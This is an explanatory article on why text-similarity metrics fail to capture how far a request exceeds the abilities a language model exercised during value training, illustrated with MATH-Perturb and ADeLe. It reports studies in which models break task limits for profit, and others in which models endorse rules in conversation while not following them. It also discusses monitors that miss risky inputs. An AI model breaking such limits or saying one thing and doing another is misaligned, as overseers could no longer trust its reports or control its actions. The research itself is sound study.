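# Why input-similarity metrics miss capability-relative novelty in language models

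## What does it mean for an input to be new to a language model?

A language model is a program that predicts text by splitting it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigning a probability to each token that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of examples, and its response to a prompt depends heavily on what those examples contained. Researchers therefore want to know how far a given input lies from the training data. People who rely on a model have less reason to expect good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because it lacks even the limited track record it has on inputs like its training examples.

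Input-similarity metrics, the standard tools for measuring how new an input is, score how close it is to a body of training text. Some count shared tokens. Others compare the angle or distance between embeddings, which are vectors that represent texts, or use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the tokens in a text. A request can score as familiar on any of these metrics even though handling it takes abilities that the model lacked, or hardly used, when its developers trained it to behave well.

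### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, much of it from the internet. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that this stage typically accounts for most of the computing power and data used in training. Tendencies that form this early may be hard to overwrite.

A pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so developers train it further. Value training is the part of this work meant to set what a model prefers, refuses and prioritises, rather than what it can do. Developers may use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards the better of the model's own answers. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning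 on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. They report gains on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training scenarios. OpenAI is reporting on its own method, but the results are evidence against the idea that value training affects only cases like its examples.

Capability training aims to improve what a model can do. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI describes using reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer. Similar training on agent tasks teaches a model to use tools and carry out work over many steps.

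Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and these later stages. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens of curated text, heavy in mathematics, science and code, to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The guide cites an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe produced strong reasoning gains on a Qwen model but failed entirely on a Llama model. The guide's explanation is that Qwen, unlike Llama, already showed some self-correction that rewards could strengthen.

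The order of training stages matters because a model's abilities can grow after value training is over. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behave well, and another on as many about systems that behave badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, so the documents came before their reasoning training. The bad documents made behaviour worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning stage. The researchers deliberately left out ordinary safety training, so the result is weak evidence about a finished product. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists as an open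 question whether values from supervised fine-tuning survive later capability-focused reinforcement learning.

It is often too strong to say that a model lacked an ability before training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a small change to the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning helped most on tasks near the edge of what the model could already do. Much capability training therefore probably strengthens abilities the model already had in a weak form. The distinction matters less for value training than it might seem, because examples that don't involve an ability contain no good or bad uses of it, whether the ability was latent or absent.

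### Values as behaviour

Here, a model's values are its stable tendencies to choose some actions over others, as seen in its behaviour. This definition assumes nothing about inner experience. *The Specification Trap* (2025) likewise separates its empirical prediction about behaviour from the question of whether a system "genuinely" holds values. It predicts that good behaviour under training conditions will not guarantee good behaviour under new ones, and that the gap between the two will grow as systems become more capable.

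A model's statements are weak evidence of those tendencies. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models act as dispatchers who pick a ship for a trading run. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. When the two later called for different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the two versions still discussed and endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates.

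### Distribution shift needs a reference set

Statisticians call the source of a set of examples its distribution. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training examples and out-of-distribution if it does not. Distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training examples and that of the inputs the model receives later.

Such a difference can arise in two places. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the right response to it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, starts from the standard decomposition

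p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) describes which inputs turn up and how often, and p(y | x) describes which response is right for a given input. If p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays put, the result is covariate shift: a program that learned to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable now receives reviews of kitchen equipment. If p(y | x) changes, the result is label shift, also known as concept shift. The review's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", a complaint about software and a compliment to mascara. The words are identical and the right answer has flipped. Both parts can also change at once, as when a model moves to a new language.

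Whether an input is new depends on which training set it is compared with, and a language model has several. Pretraining corpora contain many server logs, but a value-training set of everyday conversations may contain none, so a server log can be in-distribution for the first stage and out-of-distribution for the second. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses this difference between stages to detect unusual inputs. It treats a fine-tuned model as a stand-in for its specialised dataset and the pretrained model as a stand-in for language in general, and evaluates each input against both.

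The choice of stage can show up in behaviour too. In another run of the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues covered all seven clauses of the charter in the midtraining documents but demonstrated only five in the fine-tuning examples. The models learned those five fully. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time, against 19% for a control model that had read unrelated documents. For a version of Google's Gemma, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped much less than demonstrations did, so it would have been accurate but rather misleading to say that the two clauses "were in the training data".

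Outsiders usually cannot check any of this because developers seldom publish their corpora. The 2022 review uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test a model on new material without verifying that it is new, and it found that the share of such studies was rising. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that true out-of-distribution data is hard to define for models with vast pretraining. It therefore uses a toy model that learns from scratch on clean children's stories and then receives the stories with typos, so that the researchers could be confident the typos were new to it.

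### Near texts with far demands

A request can also become harder while the rule for a right answer stays the same. For example, "find an hour next week when Priya and Tom are both free" requires far more planning if it lists fourteen names and a page of conditions about who has to attend which part, but the right response is still an hour that suits everyone. In the formal scheme this is covariate shift, the same category as a typo, because only the inputs have changed. The 2022 review does allow data to be split more finely, by any property of interest, and mentions properties that are relative to the model under study. But p(x) alone does not distinguish a harder request from a misspelled one.

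Text-based similarity is informative, but it does not determine which abilities a task needs or whether the model had those abilities when its values were trained.

Input-similarity metrics provide a useful warning signal. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) measured distances between a pretrained language model's internal representations of texts and detected shifts from one subject area to another almost perfectly. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), language models cope with mild changes in their inputs, but their performance can drop abruptly when the text moves to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

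Suppose two models share a pretraining corpus and a value-training set, and one of them then goes through months of training on long agent tasks. A metric that compares an input's words with either set, or compares embeddings from a fixed outside model, returns the same score for both models, even though one can now do things the other can't. Perplexity does depend on the particular model, but it measures how predictable a request's wording is, and a short, plainly worded question can be very hard. In the 2023 study, models became more accurate at their task as fine-tuning went on, while distances between their internal representations became worse at flagging out-of-distribution text, which hints that capability and measured similarity are only loosely related.

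The table sorts inputs by both properties at once. It assumes a model whose value training consisted of short, everyday conversations in ordinary prose.

| | Demands within those exercised in value training | Demands above those exercised in value training |
|---|---|---|
| **Text near** | "Write a polite note to decline a wedding invitation." | "Please check this lease for me", with a sixty-page lease in which a clause near the end quietly cancels a promise on the second page |
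| **Text far** | The request for a polite note again, laid out as a database record with field names in capitals | Raw readings from a chemical plant's control system, with a request to work out which fault set off the shutdown and what to do next |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, similarity and demands point the same way. The database record is a false alarm because it looks strange but isn't difficult for a model that reads such records easily. An odd format can add difficulty, though, as when a model has to decipher a request written in cipher. The lease is a miss, which is more troubling because nothing in its wording would prompt a monitor to check it. It also shows why a model's abilities bear on its values. A model that cannot spot the hidden clause never has to decide whether to mention it, or what to do if the person asking is the landlord who put it there. Once the model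 can spot the clause, it faces those decisions, and it may still choose well even if its value training included nothing like them.

"Capability-relative novelty" is the amount by which an input's demands exceed the levels of ability that the model exercised, successfully and often, during value training. It is what separates the right-hand column from the left. The term is not established, but the idea appears in several literatures under other descriptions. *Primitives and Paths* discusses it in reinforcement learning as the "competence boundary", though the paper is about what a model can learn next and does not deal with values. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* sorts inputs by the options they open to an AI system, and observes that as capabilities grow, dangerous options become available in more contexts, so fewer inputs are safe to test. The essay *Value generalisation 2* calls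 for systems that notice when a situation is out of distribution "in a way that's relevant to the situation", which is close to a complaint about the bottom-left cell.

### Failures of ability and failures of values

A model that does badly on an unfamiliar input may be unable to do the task, or it may be competently doing something else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls incompetent behaviour on new inputs capability misgeneralisation, and reserves goal misgeneralisation for behaviour that competently advances an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that still avoids every obstacle but navigates to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Without that condition, any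 failure could be attributed to a wrong goal.

The condition matters a great deal for the right-hand column of the table. If the lease is too difficult for the model, it misses the clause because it lacks the ability. Questions about values arise when a task demands more than the model practised during value training but no more than it can do now. Later capability training can create this gap.

A model's abilities and priorities can change independently. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), models worked on tasks that limited what they were permitted to do, though breaking the limit could be profitable. Training for task success increased both legitimate work and profitable violations. Safety training reduced the violations. When the limit was loosened, the safety-trained model used the added permission and came close to the task-trained model in legitimate work, so its earlier restraint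 was not a side effect of lower ability.

Outside such controlled settings, it is often hard to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal will often look like incompetence, and that researchers could not yet show conclusively, even for the published examples, that a system had learned a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. A low score on a hard task is, by itself, evidence about ability. An experiment is evidence against a model's values only if it shows that the model could have done the right thing but did something else.

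## How do similarity metrics score an input, and what do they leave out?

The three main families of input-similarity metric represent text as word counts, as embeddings, or as a series of predictions by a language model. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) applies metrics from all three families to C4 and the Pile, two large pretraining corpora. The study shows how researchers use these metrics in practice and includes some clear cases in which the metrics fail.

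### Shared words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "round table" is a 2-gram, or bigram. If A is the set of distinct n-grams in one text and B is the set in another, a common overlap score is

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n words) that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The score is 1 when the two sets of n-grams match and 0 when they share none. Long n-grams are good for finding copied passages, because two people seldom write the same dozen words in a row by accident. Single words are a better guide to a text's language and subject.

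For whole datasets, researchers usually compare frequencies. Let P(g) be the share of n-gram g in the new data and Q(g) its share in the training corpus. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(g) · log( P(g) / Q(g) )

with the sum running over all n-grams. It is zero when the frequencies match, and it grows when the new data make heavy use of n-grams that are rare in the corpus. A word that makes up 1% of the new data and 0.01% of the corpus adds 0.01 × log(100), or about 0.05. A word that never occurs in the corpus would make the total infinite, so the formula needs some adjustment before anyone can use it on real text. Yauney and colleagues assigned every bigram to one of 10,000 bins and compared the bins, each of which collects many different bigrams.

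KL divergence is good at detecting a change of language. The same researchers used Pythia-6.9B, a model pretrained on the mostly English Pile, to classify 1,000 posts from two Stack Exchange forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, by forum. They then repeated the test with translated posts. The English version was closest to the Pile and gave the highest accuracy, and accuracy tended to fall gradually as they translated more of each post. But the divergence was too coarse to rank the other languages against one another.

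### Distances between embeddings

Word counts have an obvious weakness, which is that people can express the same thought in different words. Developers train embedding models to deal with this by giving texts with related meanings similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Write e(x) for the embedding of an input x and D for the training set. The nearest-neighbour score is then the highest cosine between the input and any training document:

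s(x) = max cos(e(x), e(d)), over all documents d in D

Yauney and colleagues used an embedding model called Sentence-T5, which turns each document into 768 numbers. Comparing one example with all of the roughly 365 million documents in C4 took 74 seconds on a distributed database. Averaging over the 1,000 closest documents ranked tasks almost identically to using only the closest one (a correlation of 0.95). An exact copy of a training document always scores 1, so the nearest-neighbour score helps detect test questions that have leaked into the training data.

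Mahalanobis distance replaces the search through individual documents with a summary of the whole training set. It uses the mean μ of the training embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely they spread in each direction:

d(x) = √( (e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ) )

Suppose the embeddings had only two coordinates, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate would have a Mahalanobis distance of 1. An input 2 units away along the second would have a distance of 4, because training texts vary much less in that direction. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* used distances between representations to detect changes of subject almost perfectly, so there is good reason for the popularity of distance-based metrics.

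MAUVE compares two whole datasets and has no value for a single input. Pillutla and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to measure the gap between machine-written and human-written text. The method embeds every document in both datasets, groups the embeddings into clusters, and records what share of each dataset falls into each cluster. That gives two histograms, P and Q. It then forms mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ running from 0 to 1, and plots one point for each mixture:

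( exp(−c · KL(Q ‖ R)), exp(−c · KL(P ‖ R)) )

where c is a scaling constant. The MAUVE score is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 for identical histograms and close to 0 for datasets that share almost no clusters. Mixtures contain some of both datasets, which avoids the infinite values that troubled the word counts.

### Perplexity

Perplexity needs no reference corpus at all, only a model and the probabilities it assigns. For an input x with n tokens, it is

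PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Training raises the probability of the text a model trains on, so a low perplexity suggests that the training data contained similar text. This makes perplexity convenient for people who can't access the training data.

A second version measures the correct answer y, with m tokens, once the model has the question:

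PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/m) · Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) )

Input perplexity and answer perplexity have similar formulas, but the first depends on how predictable the question's wording is and the second on how strongly the model expects the right answer. Yauney and colleagues computed both for a set of multiple-choice tasks called BIG-bench Lite and found almost no relationship between them, with a correlation of 0.08 for a model pretrained on C4.

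Perplexity has a mixed record as a detector of unusual inputs. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared language-model probabilities with a classifier's confidence in its own answers, using 14 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar English datasets. They distinguished background shift, a change in features such as genre or style that do not determine the right label, from semantic shift, a change in the features that do. Language-model probabilities were consistently better than classifier confidence at detecting background shift, but worse at detecting semantic shift. Both methods generally failed on challenge data, which researchers write to expose a model's weaknesses.

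Two years earlier, Nalisnick and colleagues had reported a stranger failure with images. Generative models they trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they were trained on. The house-number photographs are smoother and vary less, and simple data can receive a high likelihood even if the model has never learned from anything like it. Similarly, most language models give a very low perplexity to a page that repeats one sentence over and over, although few training documents look like that.

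Different families of similarity metrics often disagree. When Yauney and colleagues measured how close each BIG-bench Lite task was to C4, they found no statistically significant correlation between different metrics. The correlation between MAUVE and nearest-neighbour cosine was −0.48, although the two should rise together. The study covered fewer than twenty tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a claim that an input is "similar to the training data" means little without a named metric.

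### Three presenters at a round table

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited competition mathematics problems so that the text stayed close to the original but the solution changed. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. The edited version adds that they present "in a specific order", and the solver must find the probability that the first presenter was sitting next to the second and the second next to the third.

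The original has 33 words, 26 of them distinct. The edited version has 53 words, 35 of them distinct, and includes every word of the original. The word overlap is therefore 26/35, or 0.74. If we count bigrams within each sentence instead of single words, the overlap is 26/49, or 0.53.

To solve the original, count the groups of three that one can pick from ten people when order doesn't matter:

(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

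Each group of three neighbours has one person in the middle, and any of the ten people could be that person, so there are 10 such groups. The probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

Order matters in the edited version, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible line-ups. The second presenter must sit between the other two. There are ten choices for the second presenter, and the first presenter can be on either side, which makes 20 line-ups. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36. You can also get this from the first answer. The three sit together with probability 1/12, and the second presenter is in the middle in a third of those cases.

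The original problem can also be reworded without changing the calculation: "From ten guests seated in a ring, a host picks three by lot. How likely is it that those three sit side by side?" The answer is still 1/12, but the two texts share only 6 of their 40 distinct words, an overlap of 0.15. The edited problem, which requires a different calculation, has about five times as much overlap with the original. An embedding model should score the rewording much higher than word overlap does, because its meaning is nearly the same as the original's. But the edited problem's meaning is also nearly the same, so an embedding model should give it a high score too.

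Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, solved the edited problem in only half of twenty attempts. In 30% of its failures, it worked out that all three people had to be sitting together, but then ignored the condition about order and answered 1/12.

### A simple edit and a hard edit of the same problem

Huang and colleagues took 279 problems from the hardest category of MATH, a well-known collection of American high-school competition problems, and had twelve PhD students write two new versions of each. The simple edit changes details but can still be solved by the original method, while the hard edit requires a more difficult method because the original no longer works. Both versions had to stay as close as possible to the original text, and both had to change the answer so that a model couldn't score by reciting memorised answers.

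Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, print one of the sets in full. The original asks for the range of

y = (x² + 3x + 2) / (x + 1)

which means all the values that y can take. The numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so the fraction reduces to x + 2, except at x = −1, where it is undefined. The range is every real number except 1. The simple edit changes the denominator to x + 2. The same cancellation leaves x + 1, and the range is every number except −1.

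The hard edit changes the denominator to x. Nothing cancels any more, and the expression becomes y = x + 3 + 2/x. To find its range, multiply through by x and collect terms:

x² + (3 − y)x + 2 = 0

This has a real solution for x only if (y − 3)² is at least 8, so y must be at most 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17) or at least 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83). The simple edit replaces one digit and the hard edit deletes a "+ 1", but the hard edit changes the exercise from cancelling to working out when a quadratic equation has solutions.

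To check how similar the versions were, Huang and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to rank all 279 originals by cosine similarity to each edited problem. They then calculated the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right original's position, which equals 1 if the right original always comes first. Simple edits scored 0.995 and hard edits 0.986. If every miss put the right original in second place, that would be about three misses in 279 for the simple edits and eight for the hard ones. The test shows that the original remains the closest match for nearly all the edited problems. It doesn't prove that both kinds of edit lie at the same distance from the original, because finding a match among 279 assorted problems is far easier than finding one in a training corpus.

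Accuracy was another matter. The study covered 18 models, and the table gives six of them, with scores in per cent.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

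The simple edits are a control for memorisation. The original problems are public, so models may well have seen them with their solutions. If the researchers had tested only hard edits, a low score might have meant that the models had memorised the originals and failed as soon as any detail changed. Simple edits also change details, so a model with that weakness would do badly on them too. MetaMath 13B, for example, solved 32% of the originals from MATH's training portion but only 7% of their simple edits. The stronger models had more trouble with hard edits, which change the method. o1-mini lost nothing on simple edits and 16 points on hard ones, while GPT-4o lost 5 points on simple edits and a further 23 on hard ones.

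Scores also differed little between problems from MATH's training set and those from its test set. On hard edits, o1-mini scored 79% on training problems and 77% on test problems.

The control has a limit, because the hard edits required a method that was both different and, by design, harder. Any solver would probably score lower on them, including a person who had never seen the originals. To separate the effects of method and difficulty, Huang and colleagues read through 20 errors for each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors (8 cases) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (5 cases) to memorised methods, meaning the model applied the original technique or assumed the original conditions without checking whether they still held. With samples that small, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to just over 60%. The remaining errors were ordinary,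 such as algebra slips and missed cases, so difficulty alone probably explains a good part of the drop.

Plain recitation explains few of the models' wrong answers on hard edits. Only 9 of 60 for o1-mini and 14 of 169 for GPT-4o matched the answer to the original problem.

In some cases the model could do the mathematics but still gave a wrong answer. In one original problem, the task is to find all the integer solutions of an equation. The hard edit changes the equation and requires only the smallest solution, which is 10. In a quarter of its twenty attempts, o1-mini found 10 and 13 and reported both. This shows that a familiar text can prompt a familiar response when the request has changed, though it isn't evidence about the model's values.

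The researchers then put the original problem and its solution into the prompt as a worked example, which gives the model a very close neighbour to learn from. This helped a great deal on simple edits, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 58% to 83%. On hard edits, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved, while GPT-4o gained 41 and lost 31. Some of these reversals are probably chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. GPT-4o scored 43% with the original as its example and 37% with a random problem from the same subject. A close neighbour therefore helps on balance, but it misleads the model fairly often when the method no longer fits.

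### Newer models

The scores in the table are out of date. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a benchmark of the same kind, has stopped accepting new models because the top models all score close to the maximum. Gemini 3 Pro was first in January 2026 with 96.4%. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publicly available models exceed 95% on competition problems up to level 5 on a scale built from human difficulty ratings. The best current models therefore probably fail fewer than a fifth of the hard edits. The texts and their embeddings haven't changed, so the similarity between each edit and its original is the same as it was in 2025.

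Later experiments suggest that the weakness has shifted to harder problems and become less uniform across models. *RIDE* (2025) describes a way to rewrite competition problems to make them harder. On its rewritten versions of problems from the 2024 AIME, a demanding American math competition, DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking fell from 93.3% to 83.3%, while o3-mini stayed at 76.7%. The set has only thirty problems, so DeepSeek's drop amounts to three problems.

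The contrast is sharper in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which tests how well models predict the result of running a short program. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got about 99% of the original questions right. When the researchers altered the programs' inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 19.5 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall. When an altered input made a program stop with an error, GPT-5.2 named the right error 15% of the time, compared with 49% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72% for GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model in the same family as GPT-5.2. The smaller model's success makes it hard to believe that GPT-5.2 simply lacked the ability. A tendency to predict that programs finish normally seems at least as likely an explanation.

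Models can also fail on puzzles that look familiar. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, where they often confidently gave the famous solution although it no longer applied. *MatheMagic* (2025) reports a related problem in arithmetic. When the researchers changed the rules, even the larger models returned to standard arithmetic more often than chance would explain.

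Rewording a problem without changing its substance tends to lower scores less. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested models on 520 reworded variants of 130 mathematics problems. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.5 points on the variants, while the smallest version, with fewer than two billion parameters, lost 9.6. So at least for the larger model, a sizeable change in wording mattered less than the small changes of substance in the other experiments, though the problems and models differ too much for an exact comparison.

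Some apparent failures of this kind are faults in the test. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added remarks meant to be irrelevant to grade-school word problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a replication with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. It used 945 new questions because Apple had not released its own, and accuracy dropped again. An audit then found that only 117 of the added remarks were clearly irrelevant. On those questions the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. In the others, a sensible reader might have thought the remark mattered. A second auditor classified the remarks differently, but the result held. MATH-Perturb is less open to this objection, because a second annotator checked every answer and the team rechecked every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from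 theirs.

### Why the metrics miss the difference

The size of an edit doesn't determine how much it changes the solution. The annotators for MATH-Perturb produced hard edits by raising the degree of a polynomial, removing a symmetry that had made a shortcut possible, or replacing small numbers with large ones so that trying every case was no longer practical. Such edits may take only a few characters, and a word count measures only that difference in text. An embedding condenses the whole text into a fixed list of numbers that mostly reflects its subject, so two questions about presenters at a round table will tend to score as similar. This is useful for a search engine, since someone looking for one of these problems would probably be glad to find the other. Embeddings may still retain some information about difficulty. Kim and colleagues trained a small predictor on a model's own internal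 embeddings, and it identified the hard edit as the harder problem in 65% to 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Metrics that compare bodies of text can also leave out what the user wants done with the text. Yauney and colleagues reused their Stack Exchange posts but asked the model to predict whether the author had posted before or after noon. The posts were almost exactly as similar to the Pile as before, but accuracy fell to chance. This is an extreme case, because a post about bicycle brakes contains very little evidence of the time of day, and a human expert might not do much better. The result is fair evidence that familiar text does not guarantee success, but weaker evidence about any particular ability, because perhaps no ability would be enough for the task.

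Averaging can also hide a short unusual passage in a long input. Consider again the sixty-page lease with a clause near the end that cancels an earlier promise. Suppose the lease has 30,000 tokens and the model's average loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) is 2 on ordinary passages. The clause is 50 tokens long and so oddly worded that its average loss is 6. It raises the loss for the whole document from 2 to about 2.007 and the perplexity from 7.39 to 7.44, a change of less than 1%, which no monitor would flag. The real change would probably be even smaller, because a clause that quietly cancels a promise is likely to use standard legal language. Scoring the lease in small pieces would help to find strange wording, but it wouldn't help to find two ordinary clauses that contradict each other many pages apart.

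A score based only on an input's text is the same for every model, however much the comparison method improves. When one model can handle an input and another can't, a monitor that relies on this score is therefore wrong about one of them. The score also misses differences in tool access. Huang and colleagues did not let models run code, because many of the hard problems become trivial for a model that can use brute-force search. Access to a code interpreter would have made those problems easier without changing their text.

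### What perplexity gains from depending on the model

Perplexity avoids this last objection, at least in form, because it uses a particular model's probabilities. Training a model further on server logs, for example, lowers its perplexity on them. Detectors that compare a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version rely on this property, which is useful for finding out what kind of text a model has learned from.

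The demands of a task lie mostly in working out the answer, not in the wording of the prompt. Both round-table problems are written in plain, predictable English, so a model that has become much better at counting arguments is unlikely to find their text more predictable than before. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes this mismatch more likely, because it rewards a model's answers and does not train it to predict the questions. After months of such training, a model could be much more capable and still have almost the same perplexity on every prompt.

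Answer perplexity comes closer to measuring difficulty because it involves the solution, but it can still understate or overstate difficulty. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question gives the correct answer a probability of one half, which is a perplexity of only 2. A reasoning model may give "1/36" a low probability right after the question and a probability near 1 after a page of working. One can instead measure the probability after the working, but that requires running the model on the task, and it would then be easier to check its answer.

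The main limitation of answer perplexity is that it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. This works for a benchmark, but not for a monitor that must decide, before the model replies, whether a request is new to the model. A request such as "Please check this lease for me" also has many acceptable replies, so there is no single correct answer whose probability the monitor could compute.

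## How can novelty be defined by the abilities a task demands?

Education researchers have long rated exam questions by the kinds of thinking they require. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated test questions for language models in much the same way, using a method called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. The paper came out as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. Unlike a score based only on a request's text, ADeLe uses the same scales for tasks and models, so it can directly compare what a request requires with what a particular model can do.

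### Eighteen scales for a task

A demand level is how much of a given ability a task requires, on a scale that doesn't depend on any one model. ADeLe has eighteen such scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, including verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and mind modelling, which means working out what other people believe, want or feel. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to applied sciences such as medicine and law. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover what the researchers call extraneous factors. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have already appeared on the internet or in a textbook or test. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to read and complete the task.

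Volume has its own scale because a longer task can be harder even if no single part of it is. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if every answer is right, are easier to fail than one addition but require no more quantitative reasoning. The researchers also rate how hard each answer is to guess, and a multiple-choice question with four options scores 75%.

Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 (the task doesn't need the ability) to 5+ (it needs a very high level), and gives three example tasks for each. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a task at level l, so nearly everyone can solve a task at level 1, one in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in ten thousand at level 5. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. The researchers used the same rule for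 every scale so that level 3 in law would be comparable with level 3 in logic.

One of the researchers' examples is the Sally-Anne test from psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. To predict where Sally will look, you have to separate what she believes from what is true. The researchers suggest that this question may be at level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle of the form "all A are B, some B are C" may be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for mind modelling.

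The rating for the Sally question is hard to reconcile with the rule of thumb that only one person in a thousand should be able to solve a level 4 task. Most children can answer the question by about age five. The example still shows that two questions can be hard in entirely different ways, but the mismatch also shows that the levels are judgements.

People could apply the rubrics by hand, but with 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks to rate, the researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained one rubric and one question, and GPT-4o reasoned step by step before giving a whole-number rating from 0 to 5. It rated each question on 18 rubrics, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

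### From test results to an ability profile

A model's ability level is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues ran each model on the rated questions and plotted its success rate against the demand level on each scale. Most questions need several abilities at once. If a question needs level 2 in natural science and level 5 in logic, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model's ability in science. So at each level of a scale, the researchers kept only the questions rated no higher than that level on every other scale.

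For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, this left 3,785 questions on the natural science scale. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and it crossed 50% at level 4.3. The model's ability in natural science is therefore 4.3, which means it solves about half the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

Unlike a test score, an ability level doesn't depend on how many questions the test has at each level. Llama answered about 62% of those questions correctly. If the test included 500 more copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, Llama's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. The estimate also uses only Llama's results, so it doesn't change when another developer releases a better model.

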